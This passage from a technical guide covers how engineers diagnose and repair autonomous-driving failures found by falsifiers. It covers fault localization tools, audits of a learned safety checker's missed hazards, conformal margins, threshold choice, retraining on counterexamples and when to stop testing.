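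The module whose messages change first may still be working correctly. If the safe run has a truck in a different place, correct perception will report a different position before the planner reacts. A setting that prevents an accident may only hide its cause. In one type of accident, a car running LAV stopped because its network responded to a traffic light meant for another direction. ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which increases the risk of ignoring a real red light even more than in the roundabout example.

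Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards in 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every changed setting raised the success rate. But small variations on accident scenes are a limited test of how the car would behave at ordinary traffic lights.

### Diagnosing from a recording

An engineer who has only a recording cannot rerun the drive, but the later part of the recording can serve as ground truth for the earlier part, because it shows where the other vehicles went. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses this to judge the predictions that the driving software made before a crash. If the predictions were right, *ACAV* checks whether the planned path was safe, and then whether the car followed it.

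The tool identified causes in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo crashes:

| Cause | Times found |
|---|---|
| Ignored a vehicle that mattered | 26 |
| Predicted the wrong path for a vehicle | 51 |
| Made a wrong decision, such as to overtake | 17 |
| Planned an unsafe speed | 67 |
| Failed to follow its planned path | 103 |

That is an average of 2.6 causes per crash. All the crashes happened in rain or snow, which explains why the car failed to follow its plan in each one. Without that cause, the average is still 1.6, which suggests that mixed causes are common.

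None of the five causes is a perception fault. If the recording contains only the objects the car detected, a pedestrian it missed will not appear in the analysis.

Sun and colleagues also injected known faults into Apollo and recorded 1,206 crashes. ACAV identified the right cause for 96.4% of the prediction faults and 85.7% of the planning faults. When it found several causes, it selected the one that lasted clearly longer than the others. In 105 of its 142 misses, it found several related causes but could not pick out the right one. Duration is a poor measure of importance, since a car may skid slightly for a whole drive but crash because its perception software failed for one second.

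*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* presents HINT, which gives the recording to language-model agents. Signal temporal logic monitors find when the violation occurred, and the agents receive a description of the scene, a top-down view and the modules' messages. They propose a suspect, then run a prepared check on the recorded data. The agents must decide whether an abnormal output is the original fault, the effect of an earlier fault, an attempt to compensate for one, or irrelevant.

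HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 52% to over 99%. Without the scene description, it identified the right module for only three, and half its attempts timed out.

HINT also did better than ACAV and a method based on *MoDitector*'s error measures on both the real bugs and 63 injected faults. The error measures often flagged a module that was only passing on an earlier fault. ACAV was more competitive on collisions than on the benchmark's other failures, which it was not designed to explain. These included breaking a traffic rule and failing to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle.

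The benchmark contains faults in control, planning and prediction, but none in perception. HINT's accuracy therefore does not show that the method can tell a perception fault from a planning fault, the distinction that matters most here. HINT also assumes one dominant faulty module, so it does not handle failures with mixed causes.

Once HINT has identified a module, it goes further than most tools by ranking suspect classes and functions. For seven of the nine real bugs, the faulty class was among its first five suggestions. HINT does not find the exact lines of code responsible for a failure, but *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (January 2026) reported that no automated tool could.

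### Consistency checks inside perception

Perception has several parts, such as a camera detector, a lidar detector and a program that combines their results. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, identify faulty parts without ground truth by comparing the parts' outputs. If the camera and lidar detectors report different objects, at least one of them is probably wrong, but this comparison cannot show which. The paper's method combines many such tests and looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results.

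An engineer can use the same idea when a learned checker flags a recorded drive. Suppose the checker's network reports a pedestrian 4 metres ahead, while the car's camera and lidar detectors both report an empty road. The comparisons then give these results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Checker and camera | Disagree |
| Checker and lidar | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar | Agree |

The smallest explanation is a single fault in the checker, which would make the counterexample spurious. But the results would be the same if the camera and lidar had both missed a real pedestrian. In that case, dismissing the counterexample would hide the kind of failure the falsifier is meant to find.

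One of the models that Antonante and colleagues propose allows for such shared mistakes. Another, called Noisy-OR, assumes that each fault has an independent chance of being detected. Suppose a comparison detects each fault 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. With one faulty detector, it passes 10% of the time, and with two, only 1%. But detectors with the same blind spot can make the same mistake, so the comparison is more likely to pass when both are faulty than when only one is. If the car's own sensors disagree with a flag, an engineer should therefore look at the images before rejecting it.

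### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end driving network may have no list of objects that an engineer could replace with the true one. Even if it outputs detections, its planner may use internal numbers that have no agreed meaning and therefore no correct values.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perception failures from planning failures in two such networks, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, which also output the vehicles they detect. In the simulated tests, the car met a stationary vehicle, an oncoming one or one approaching from the side. The researchers counted a crash as a planning failure if the network had detected the other vehicle in at least half of the cases where it was 5 to 35 metres away.

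By this measure, planning accounted for 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's crashes and 95.8% of SparseDrive's. Requiring detection only 30% of the time raised DiffusionDrive's share to 97.8%, and requiring 70% lowered it to 89.3%.

A late detection can still pass this test. Suppose a car with the running example's brakes approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second. The network misses the vehicle from 35 metres to 20 metres, then detects it in every frame. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at 5 metres per second. The network still detected the vehicle in about 56% of the frames, so the crash counts as a planning failure. With detection from 35 metres, the car would have stopped 12.5 metres short of the vehicle.

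Long early misses were probably uncommon, because DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle 84% of the time even beyond 15 metres. A more serious problem is that the test does not check for errors in estimated speed and direction. A network can detect an oncoming car in every frame and still be wrong about where it is going. The test then attributes the crash to planning, although the error was in perception or prediction.

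Seyam and colleagues also found a way to give these networks something close to ground truth. They copied each network's planning part and trained a small adapter to translate the true scene into the internal numbers that part takes as input. They built this to generate training scenes, but an engineer could also use it to replay a crash.

The results of such a replay would be hard to interpret. On recorded driving data, the copies predicted only 57% of the collisions in SparseDrive's planned paths and 54% of those in DiffusionDrive's. If a collision disappears, correct perception may have prevented it, or the adapter may have translated the scene badly.

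Retraining provides more direct evidence. Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning part of each network on 50 generated scenes. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Better planning can therefore prevent many of these crashes. But as the example of the cautious planner showed, better perception might have prevented some of the same ones.

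Other recent work describes failures of end-to-end systems without dividing them between perception and planning:

- *CorrectAD* (2025) uses a language model to group failed scenes by the features they share.
- *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) maps which parts of six camera images influenced the planned path, and investigates whether these maps can predict risky plans.
- *ReasonBreak* (2026) studies networks that write out their reasoning, and measures how far corrupted inputs had changed the reasoning and the path just before an incident. It warns that these measurements do not establish the cause, because early deviations grow as the simulation continues.
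- *AgentMoT* (2026) has more parts to examine, because its system can choose between several driving networks and call on separate driving skills. It distinguishes errors in the networks' own actions, the choice of network, the agent's decisions and the execution of a skill.

An engineer can also change the scene, which doesn't require access to the network's interior. ROCAS can still find the object that triggers an end-to-end system's failure, although it can't identify a faulty module or setting. To learn more about perception, the engineer can keep every position and speed fixed and change only the scene's appearance. If the car hits a pedestrian in a dark coat but stops for one in a light coat, the failure depends on appearance, which points to perception. If it hits the pedestrian in every colour of coat and in good light, a planning fault is more likely but not certain, because a scene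 that looks clear to a person may still be difficult for the network.

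## Finding the hazards the predicate missed

Investigating a counterexample shows whether the flagged run contains a hazard, but not whether the checker missed hazards in the runs it passed. Suppose two checkers judge the same 100,000 runs, 100 of which contain a hazard. One flags 95 of these and the other flags 10, and neither raises a false alarm. An engineer who investigates the flags will confirm all of them in both cases, so the confirmation rate does not distinguish the good checker from the bad one.

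When a falsifier finds no counterexamples, the result is even harder to interpret, because the car may be safe or the checker may be missing hazards. As a quick test, the engineer can switch off the car's brakes and run a few dozen scenarios with different pedestrians, light levels and backgrounds. If the checker passes a run in which the car hits someone, the lack of counterexamples is very weak evidence that the car is safe.

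To measure how many hazards a predicate missed, someone has to examine the runs it did not flag. Liang and colleagues could count the violations their tool missed because drivers also judged the cases it had not flagged. Fremont and colleagues took scenarios that had passed in simulation, ran them on a track, and found an unsafe run.

### Auditing passed runs

If the simulator stores positions and the condition is geometric, the program that rechecks flagged runs can also recheck every passed run. Sampling is necessary when people have to judge the runs or when ground truth takes a lot of work to obtain.

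If a share p of the passed runs contain a hazard, a random sample of 300 will contain none with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability is about 5% when p is 1%, so an audit that finds no misses in 300 runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on p. Among 99,000 passed runs, up to about 990 could contain a missed hazard within that limit.

In the earlier rare-hazard example, only 100 of the 100,000 runs were hazardous. A checker that labeled all 100 safe would still have a 74% chance of passing this audit of 300 reviews. To put an upper limit of 10 on the number of missed hazards, the engineer would need about 30,000 reviews without finding a miss. At a minute each, those would take 500 hours, compared with 5 hours for 300 reviews.

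Estimating a miss rate takes even more reviews than putting an upper limit on it. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the relative error of a simple random estimate as roughly 1/√(Nμ), where N is the number of runs and μ is the probability of the event. To measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10%, an engineer would have to review 100,000 runs.

Reviewers also miss hazards. If they notice only 80% of them, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%. The engineer can estimate the reviewers' detection rate by mixing in runs with known hazards. The audited runs should come from random scenarios rather than the falsifier's search, because the search tends to avoid scenes where the checker overestimates distances.

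### Choosing which runs to audit

An audit finds more misses if it concentrates on runs likely to contain them. Suppose a checker has passed 100 hazards among 99,000 runs, and 80 of those hazards are in the 4,000 runs with readings less than 2 metres above the threshold.

| Runs audited | Misses found, on average | 95% limit on missed hazards if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from all passed runs | 0.3 | 990 |
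| 300 from the group near the threshold | 6 | 40 in that group, no limit for the rest |
| 150 near the threshold and 150 from the rest | 3 | 80 near the threshold, 1,900 in the rest |

Auditing only near the threshold finds 20 times as many misses, but it leaves 95,000 runs unexamined. The mixed audit lets the engineer estimate the total number of missed hazards by weighting each miss. A miss found near the threshold counts as about 27 hazards (4,000 / 150), and one found elsewhere counts as about 630, so a single miss away from the threshold would dominate the estimate.

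Sampling near the threshold relies on the checker's errors being small. If its network never detects the pedestrian, the checker assigns the run a default value far above the threshold. To find such runs, the engineer needs a measure of danger that does not depend on the checker, such as the car's speed when a lidar pulse returned from a nearby object.

Two measures from object detection could help rank the runs by severity. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) groups objects by collision risk and measures recall for each group. Ordinary recall is 50% when a detector finds two of four objects, even if the two it missed were right in front of the car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) scores detections using simple constraints on their bounding boxes, and validates the score against collision rates in simulated driving. Both measures need the objects' true positions, so someone has to annotate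 recorded drives first.

### Searching for disagreement

Instead of waiting for a random sample to contain a miss, an engineer can search for one. The falsifier needs a new specification, "the run contains no hazard, or the checker flags it". In signal temporal logic, the robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two values. If r is the true robustness and m is the checker's reading, the falsifier therefore minimises

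max(r, −m)

This is negative only if r is negative and m is positive, meaning the run contains a hazard but the checker passed it.

In the running example, suppose the car's network detects the pedestrian later in dim light, so the car brakes after 1.6 seconds instead of 1. As in an earlier example, the checker's separate network overestimates the distance to pedestrians in dark coats by 4 metres.

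| Scene | True robustness r | Checker's reading m | max(r, −m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light, light coat | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bright light, dark coat | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Dim light, light coat | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dim light, dark coat | −1 | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary falsifier minimises m, so it returns the light coat in dim light and never reports the dark one. The disagreement search returns the dark coat in dim light.

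If the checker gives only yes or no, the engineer can minimise r alone and keep the hazards the checker passes. This needs no new objective, but the search may spend most of its time on hazards the checker already detects.

The engineer can get the true robustness from the simulator state even if the checker will later run on recorded video, which has no simulator state. The scenario script can supply the answer for a condition like "a pedestrian is about to step into the road", because it determines when the pedestrian will move. For a condition like "drives reasonably", the engineer can search for cases where two learned predicates disagree and have people judge them, but this search will never find a hazard that both predicates miss.

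Disagreement search is most valuable when the car and the checker share a detector. Suppose the shared detector never detects the pedestrian in the dark coat. The car hits the pedestrian, so r is −5, while the checker uses its default distance of 100 metres, so m is 95. An ordinary falsifier would move its search away from this crash, but the disagreement search gives it −5, the lowest possible score.

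The engineer can then replace the checker's detector with one that has different training data and a different architecture, as Xie and colleagues recommend, and count how many of these crashes the new checker still passes. If it passes most of them, the two detectors share a blind spot. The engineer should also repeat the search with the new checker, which may have blind spots of its own.

An engineer can't infer the miss rate from the number of misses a search finds, because fifty results may all show the same rare coat. To find out how often that coat causes a miss, the engineer has to go back to random scenarios.

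### Adding a calibrated margin

An engineer can also make the checker more cautious by flagging every run with a reading below a positive margin instead of below zero. The engineer can use conformal prediction to choose the margin from data without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution.

Suppose an engineer draws 19 random runs, computes the true robustness of each, and subtracts it from the checker's reading to get the error. The three largest overestimates are 1.7, 2.1 and 3.4 metres. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when added to the original 19. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of being at most 2.1 metres, the 18th smallest of the original errors. Subtracting 2.1 metres from the checker's reading thus gives a lower limit on the true robustness in at least 90% of new runs.

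In general, for K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is the error at position

(K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If that position is greater than K, there are too few runs and the margin is infinite. A failure probability of 10% requires at least 9 runs, and one of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The 90% refers to all runs, not to hazardous ones. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a hazard, every hazard could fall within the 10% of runs where the limit fails. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, report numbers that show the difference. They trained networks to predict the robustness of temporal formulas from small overhead images of recorded Waymo traffic, and calibrated the margins on 1,066 recordings. The table gives the results for a requirement that was truly satisfied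 at 96% of moments:

| What the 90% guarantee covers | Margin | Moments certified as safe | Unsafe moments certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random moment in each recording | 2.11 | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Every moment in a recording | 6.02 | 52.0% | 0% |

In the first row, 98.5% of the certifications were correct, yet the monitor certified nearly a third of the unsafe moments. The stronger guarantee removed these errors, but the monitor could then certify only about half of all moments.

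The size of the margin also depends on whether the engineer calibrates single frames or the result of the whole formula. In a simulated crossing with three pedestrians, Hoxha and colleagues tested a requirement covering the current frame and the 16 before it. Calibrating the frame-by-frame predictions gave a margin of 2.25, because it had to cover the worst error in any of the frames. Calibrating a direct prediction of the formula's robustness gave a margin of 0.56. The requirement was satisfied almost all the time, but the frame-by-frame monitor certified only 60.0% of moments, while the direct monitor certified 87.4%. For a falsifier, the engineer should therefore calibrate the robustness of complete runs.

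The engineer can control misses directly by calibrating on hazards alone. They draw 19 hazardous runs at random, sort the checker's readings, and flag any new run whose reading is at or below the 18th lowest. A new hazard from the same distribution then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. If 1 run in 1,000 is hazardous, collecting those 19 takes about 19,000 random runs with ground truth.

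### Why the guarantee fails during a search

All of these guarantees require the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, but a falsifier selects runs to find failures. If it moves towards dim scenes because the car brakes later there, and the checker's errors are also larger in dim light, the 20 places in the ranking are no longer equally likely. A disagreement search looks for the largest overestimates, so every run it returns could fall outside the guarantee.

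Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extended the method to new data that differ from the calibration data by a limited amount. One of their measures of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation is at most ε, the margin becomes the error at position

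(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

In the example with 19 runs, a shift of 5% raises the position from 18th to 19th and the margin from 2.1 to 3.4 metres. With any larger shift, the margin is infinite. More calibration data would allow a finite margin for some larger shifts, but once ε reaches δ, the margin is infinite however much data there is.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on the altitude of a simulated F-16, with an allowed failure probability of 20%. The noise in the altitude had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data, a shift they estimated at 0.142. The adjusted method used roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 80th and achieved the intended 80% coverage, which the unadjusted version did not. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, moving the starting area of a box by 1 centimetre along each horizontal axis produced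 an estimated shift of 0.051.

A falsifier's search creates much larger shifts. If all its scenarios come from a region that makes up 1% of the calibration distribution, the total variation distance between the search and calibration distributions is at least 0.99. Only the shift in the checker's errors matters, and it may be smaller. But measuring it requires ground truth for the runs in the search, and an engineer who has that can compute the correct verdicts directly.

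Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the adjusted method to drone swarms and note that the size of the shift is often not known exactly in advance. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the new data. This reweighting can't help if the search reaches scenes unlike any in the calibration set.

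A practical alternative is to recalibrate after the search. The engineer defines the region where the search ended, draws new random scenarios from it, obtains ground truth for them and computes a new margin. The guarantee then holds for further random draws from that region.

A fixed margin does not change where the search goes, because subtracting 2.1 metres from every reading leaves the scenarios in the same order. The falsifier will return more runs, but its optimiser will still move away from scenarios with dark coats.

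### From a confusion matrix to a whole run

Developers often have error rates for single images but not for whole runs. A confusion matrix records, for each true state, how often a network produces each possible output. Researchers have used these matrices to calculate how often a whole system will fail, and an engineer can calculate a checker's miss rate similarly.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a car that must stop beside a pedestrian on the pavement. In each image, its network has a 10 in 15 chance of recognising the pedestrian, a 2 in 15 chance of reporting some other object, and a 3 in 15 chance of reporting nothing. The car slows down for both pedestrians and objects. Starting at its top speed, it has to slow down at each of nine steps and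 then recognise the pedestrian at the last one:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints the result as 0.895, but the formula gives 0.0895. With a network that recognises the pedestrian in two thirds of images, this car therefore stops correctly in about 9% of runs.

The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But a network that misses a dark coat in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so this assumption can make a checker's misses seem much rarer than they are, as with the earlier estimate of rare crashes.

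A separate matrix for each condition reduces this problem. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, had built a single set of matrices for Boeing's TaxiNet from 11,108 images, and stated that their analysis assumed representative images and no distribution shift. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, then divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight:

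| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the correct figure for bright conditions and little more than half the correct figure for dark ones. A checker's overall miss rate can likewise hide a high miss rate in one condition, so an engineer should measure misses separately for each light level and type of clothing. This only works for conditions that someone has thought to separate, and a disagreement search can suggest which conditions to separate.

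Small samples add uncertainty. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but their tool could not analyze more than four time steps within two hours.

The calculation can also run in reverse. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that derives the detection rates a network must reach for the whole system to meet its requirement. An engineer could likewise decide how many missed hazards are acceptable, then calculate the error rates the checker must meet in each condition.

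### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. The table uses the earlier noise model, in which the true robustness averages 10 metres with a standard deviation of 3, and the checker's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre. About 43 in 100,000 random runs contain a hazard.

| Flag readings below | Missed hazards | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra hazard caught |
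|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 11.5 | 47 | – |
| 1 m | 2.8 | 181 | 15 |
| 2 m | 0.3 | 528 | 140 |
| 3 m | 0.02 | 1,300 | 2,600 |

The best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If a missed hazard is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the engineer should choose 1 metre from this table, because going to 2 metres adds 140 false alarms for each hazard it catches. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly, the choice is 2 metres. More generally, flagging a run is worthwhile when

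chance of a hazard > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as raising a false flag, the engineer should flag any run with more than about a 0.1% chance of containing a hazard, and accept that most flags will be false.

A false alarm mainly wastes the time it takes to dismiss it. If the simulator stores positions, a program can dismiss it in a fraction of a second, so the threshold can be very cautious. If three people have to watch each run for ten minutes, 528 false alarms take 264 hours of work. The harm from a miss is harder to estimate, because it depends on how serious the hazard is and whether a later test would find it.

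False alarms in a car's perception also reduce safety. Badithela and colleagues found that a classifier tuned to miss fewer pedestrians made their car more likely to stop when it should, but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement. They conclude that maximising detection is not always the best way to meet a set of formal requirements. A checker can be more cautious than the car's perception because its false alarms don't make the car brake.

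The table applies only when all errors are small. No useful threshold will catch a pedestrian the checker's network never detects, so the engineer has to change the network or its input.

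## Repairing the predicate or the system, and reporting the result

Once an engineer knows why the checker flagged each run, every cause calls for a different repair:

| Cause | What to do |
|---|---|
| Planning fault | Change the planner, then rerun the scenario |
| Perception fault | Retrain the car's network, or make the planner tolerate the error |
| Checker error | Add the images, with correct labels, to the checker's training data |
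| Simulator fault | Repair the simulator, then rerun the scenario |
| No car could have avoided it | Narrow the parameter ranges |
| Unresolved | Keep the run and list it in the report |

A repair may work only on the exact scenario that failed. *Bug2Scenario* turns one failure into a set of new tests with the same root cause. A language model proposes changes to the weather, the routes and the other road users, and fixed rules build the scenarios. If two crossing paths caused the collision, they still cross in the new tests.

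Some perception faults can be corrected without retraining. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes 54 simulated driving scenarios. All were safe with perfect perception, but only 9 were safe with the car's own network. The researchers used data to estimate which true states could have produced each network output, then corrected the output during the drive. This prevented 33 of the 45 failures and caused no new ones. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated range.

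### The refinement loop

Some falsifiers search a learned model of the system and use the errors they find to improve the model. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, describe a recent version:

1. Run the original system with a random input and record the trace.
2. Train a neural network on all the traces so far to predict how the system's state changes over time.
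3. Fit a short formula to the network, so that an optimiser can calculate exact slopes.
4. Find the input for which the formula predicts the lowest robustness.
5. Run that input on the original system. If the system violates the specification, return the trace as a counterexample. If not, add the trace to the training data and go back to step 2.

They tested the method on a magnet floating above a coil, with a neural network controlling its height. Two specifications require the magnet to settle near a new target height within about 2 seconds, and a third describes the first 3 seconds in more detail. The table compares the method with FReaK, the only other tool that succeeded in every attempt on all three when tools could choose their inputs freely:

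| Specification | Kötz and colleagues: successes, average runs | FReaK: successes, average runs |
|---|---|---|
| Settling, tighter tolerance | 10 of 10, 3.0 runs | 10 of 10, 2.0 runs |
| Settling, looser tolerance | 10 of 10, 2.4 runs | 10 of 10, 30.9 runs |
| First 3 seconds | 6 of 10, 4.8 runs | 10 of 10, 192.3 runs |

The method needs very few runs of the original system, but Kötz and colleagues stopped each attempt after 10, which may explain the four failures. The results provide less evidence about how well retraining repairs the model. When the method needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimiser had failed to find a solution, not because the model had predicted a false violation.

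Sometimes the original system violated the specification even though the optimiser had failed. Kötz and colleagues did not count these cases as successes, which is fair when comparing methods, but an engineer should keep them because the violations are real.

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) reports that an earlier version of the basic loop found 23.9% more violations than S-TaLiRo in 31.3% less time. Kundu and colleagues exclude spurious inputs instead of retraining their neural network. On one specification, they had to exclude inputs up to nine times before they found a real violation.

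### Why a predicate is harder to repair

In step 5, the original system supplies the right answer. A rerun can't supply the correct verdict for a learned predicate, so the engineer has to get it from the simulator state, the scene parameters or people.

The loop also corrects only false predictions of a violation. It runs the original system where the model predicts a violation, so it may never discover a violation in a case the model predicts to be safe. A checker repaired only with its own false alarms has the same problem. If an engineer adds 500 images labelled "no pedestrian within 5 metres" and no images of missed pedestrians, retraining will tend to make the network report fewer pedestrians, including real ones.

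*AutoSpec* (2026) repairs safety rules for AI agents by narrowing rules that raise false alarms and broadening rules that miss unsafe runs. This requires correct labels for both flagged and passed runs. For a learned checker, an audit of passed runs or a disagreement search can find the missed hazards.

### Designing the controller around perception errors

Counterexamples can also be used to design a controller that tolerates an unreliable network. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) first choose controller settings that would be safe if perception were accurate. VerifAI then searches a full simulation for violations. The method groups similar perception errors from the resulting traces and fits an upper and a lower limit to each group. It then chooses new settings that are safe within those limits and repeats the search.

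In one test, a car had to stop for traffic cones without braking so early that the car behind hit it. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones. The controller used the estimate only when it was below a set limit. Otherwise, it slowed the car to a moderate speed once it detected the cones. The limit was initially 25 metres. The search found runs in which the network estimated less than 25 metres when the cones were much farther away, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. After 40 counterexamples, the method had lowered the limit to 16.5 metres, and VerifAI found no more violations.

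In a second test, a car had to stay in its lane using an accurate heading and an unreliable camera estimate of its distance from the lane's centre. After 11 counterexamples, the method raised the weight on the heading from 0.5 to 3.93 and lowered the weight on the camera estimate from 0.8 to 0.63. Uniform random sampling had not produced these counterexamples.

The method treats perception error as zero wherever it has no counterexamples, and a run counts as successful when the falsifier finds nothing within a fixed number of attempts. A perception error that the search never reaches stays out of the model, and the controller may not tolerate it. Ghosh and colleagues used true distances to judge safety. If a learned checker judged it instead, one false alarm could make the controller more cautious about an error that never occurred.

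### Retraining on counterexamples

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, measured how much a network improves when it trains on its own mistakes. They generated road pictures with cars in known positions, so every picture had a correct label. The object detector SqueezeDet trained on 1,500 of them and reached a precision of 98.5% on ordinary test pictures, meaning that 98.5% of the cars it reported were real.

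They then collected pictures that the detector got wrong, added 750 of them to the training data, and kept others for testing. Some came from random sampling and others from cross-entropy sampling, a search that concentrates on regions where it has already found errors. The table gives the precision on the test pictures:

| Training data | Tested on random counterexamples | Tested on cross-entropy counterexamples |
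|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 61.7% | 37.2% |
| With cropped, flipped and blurred pictures added | 69.1% | 39.2% |
| With random counterexamples added | 76.3% | 58.9% |
| With cross-entropy counterexamples added | 77.8% | 61.4% |

Counterexamples helped much more than ordinary altered copies, and the gains carried over from one sampling method to the other. The experiment used only generated pictures, so it doesn't show how much the detector would improve on real roads.

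*CooTest* (2024) found similar benefits for vehicles that share sensor data. Retraining on generated test scenes raised average precision by 7.7% to 22.7% and reduced errors caused by misleading shared data by 25.9% to 76%.

### How repairs fail

Retraining can move errors instead of removing them. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) notes that even two networks with the same design and training data can have similar average error rates but make errors on different images. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) compared an image classifier with an updated version that had also learned new classes. The error rate on the original ImageNet classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but the new version misclassified some images that the old version had classified correctly. These made up 6.1% of the test images for those classes.

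The same risk appears in a whole system, the aircraft system TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues took a retrained version that met its requirement in 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. The rate rose to 85% when the added images were general runway images, but fell to 73% when they showed the intersection where the aircraft often failed. An engineer should therefore rerun old successes as well as old failures after each repair. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also make a network easier to fool with small changes to an image, so the engineer should repeat the search too.

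Another tempting repair is to require stronger evidence before the checker flags a run. In the earlier noise model, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for the checker's error, suppose the engineer flags only readings below −1 metre instead of below 0:

| Per 100,000 random runs | Flag below 0 m | Flag below −1 m |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 47 | 8 |
| Missed hazards, out of 43 | 11.5 | 25 |
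| Share of flags that are real | 40% | 69% |

The flags become more reliable, but the checker now misses more than half the hazards. Anyone who looks only at the flagged runs will think the checker has improved.

Excluding scenes that the checker gets wrong can hide real faults. If the checker often fails in dim light, the car's own network may fail there too, so an engineer who removes dim scenes from the search may miss the car's worst crashes. Learned rules that exclude unavoidable failures carry the same risk. It is safer to keep the scenes and judge them with simulator state or human reviewers.

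A repaired checker may no longer be independent of the tests used to repair it. In the SqueezeDet experiment, the detector trained on random counterexamples scored 76.3% on new ones from the same source, but only 58.9% on those from the cross-entropy search. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the repair. The checker can also lose its independence from the car's network if an engineer adds the same images to both networks' training data.

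### When to stop

When a search finds no new failures, there may be none left, or the search may be unable to find those that remain. Dreossi and colleagues needed about 6 hours to complete their first round of retraining, 14 for the second and 26 for the third, and gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing difficulty as informal evidence that the network was improving. But those rounds used random sampling, which had found 103 mistakes in 10,000 attempts on the original network, compared with 329 for a sampler guided by earlier errors.

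A score calculated from the search's own samples can also be misleading. In a test in *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), such a score passed its target of 0.9 several times while a separate grid of test points showed that the search was still inadequate. A second condition kept the search going until the grid score also reached 0.9.

*Part-X* (2021) presents a falsifier that estimates the probability that violations remain and identifies where they may be. With a learned checker, it would estimate the probability that flags remain, rather than hazards. For generative simulators, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *WM-Cov* that testing stop when new runs add little coverage and few new types of valid failure, and the estimated failure rate has a narrow uncertainty range. The share of simulator artefacts must also be low, and every required condition must have been tested.

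Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that scenario testing still has no satisfactory stopping rule. They distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. A falsifier does debug testing, and the number of faults it finds is a poor guide to the failure rate in use because some faults almost never cause a failure. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

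An engineer can therefore use the falsifier to find faults and a fresh random sample to decide when to stop:

1. Define a distribution of realistic scenarios and the highest acceptable hazard rate.
2. Search and repair until new failures become rare.
3. Freeze the car's software, draw new random scenarios, and get the true verdict for every run, including those that the checker passes.
4. Accept the car only if the sample contains no hazard. If it contains one, repair the car and repeat the test with a new sample.

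The sample size can come from a formula in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains for test drives. Applied to simulated runs, it is

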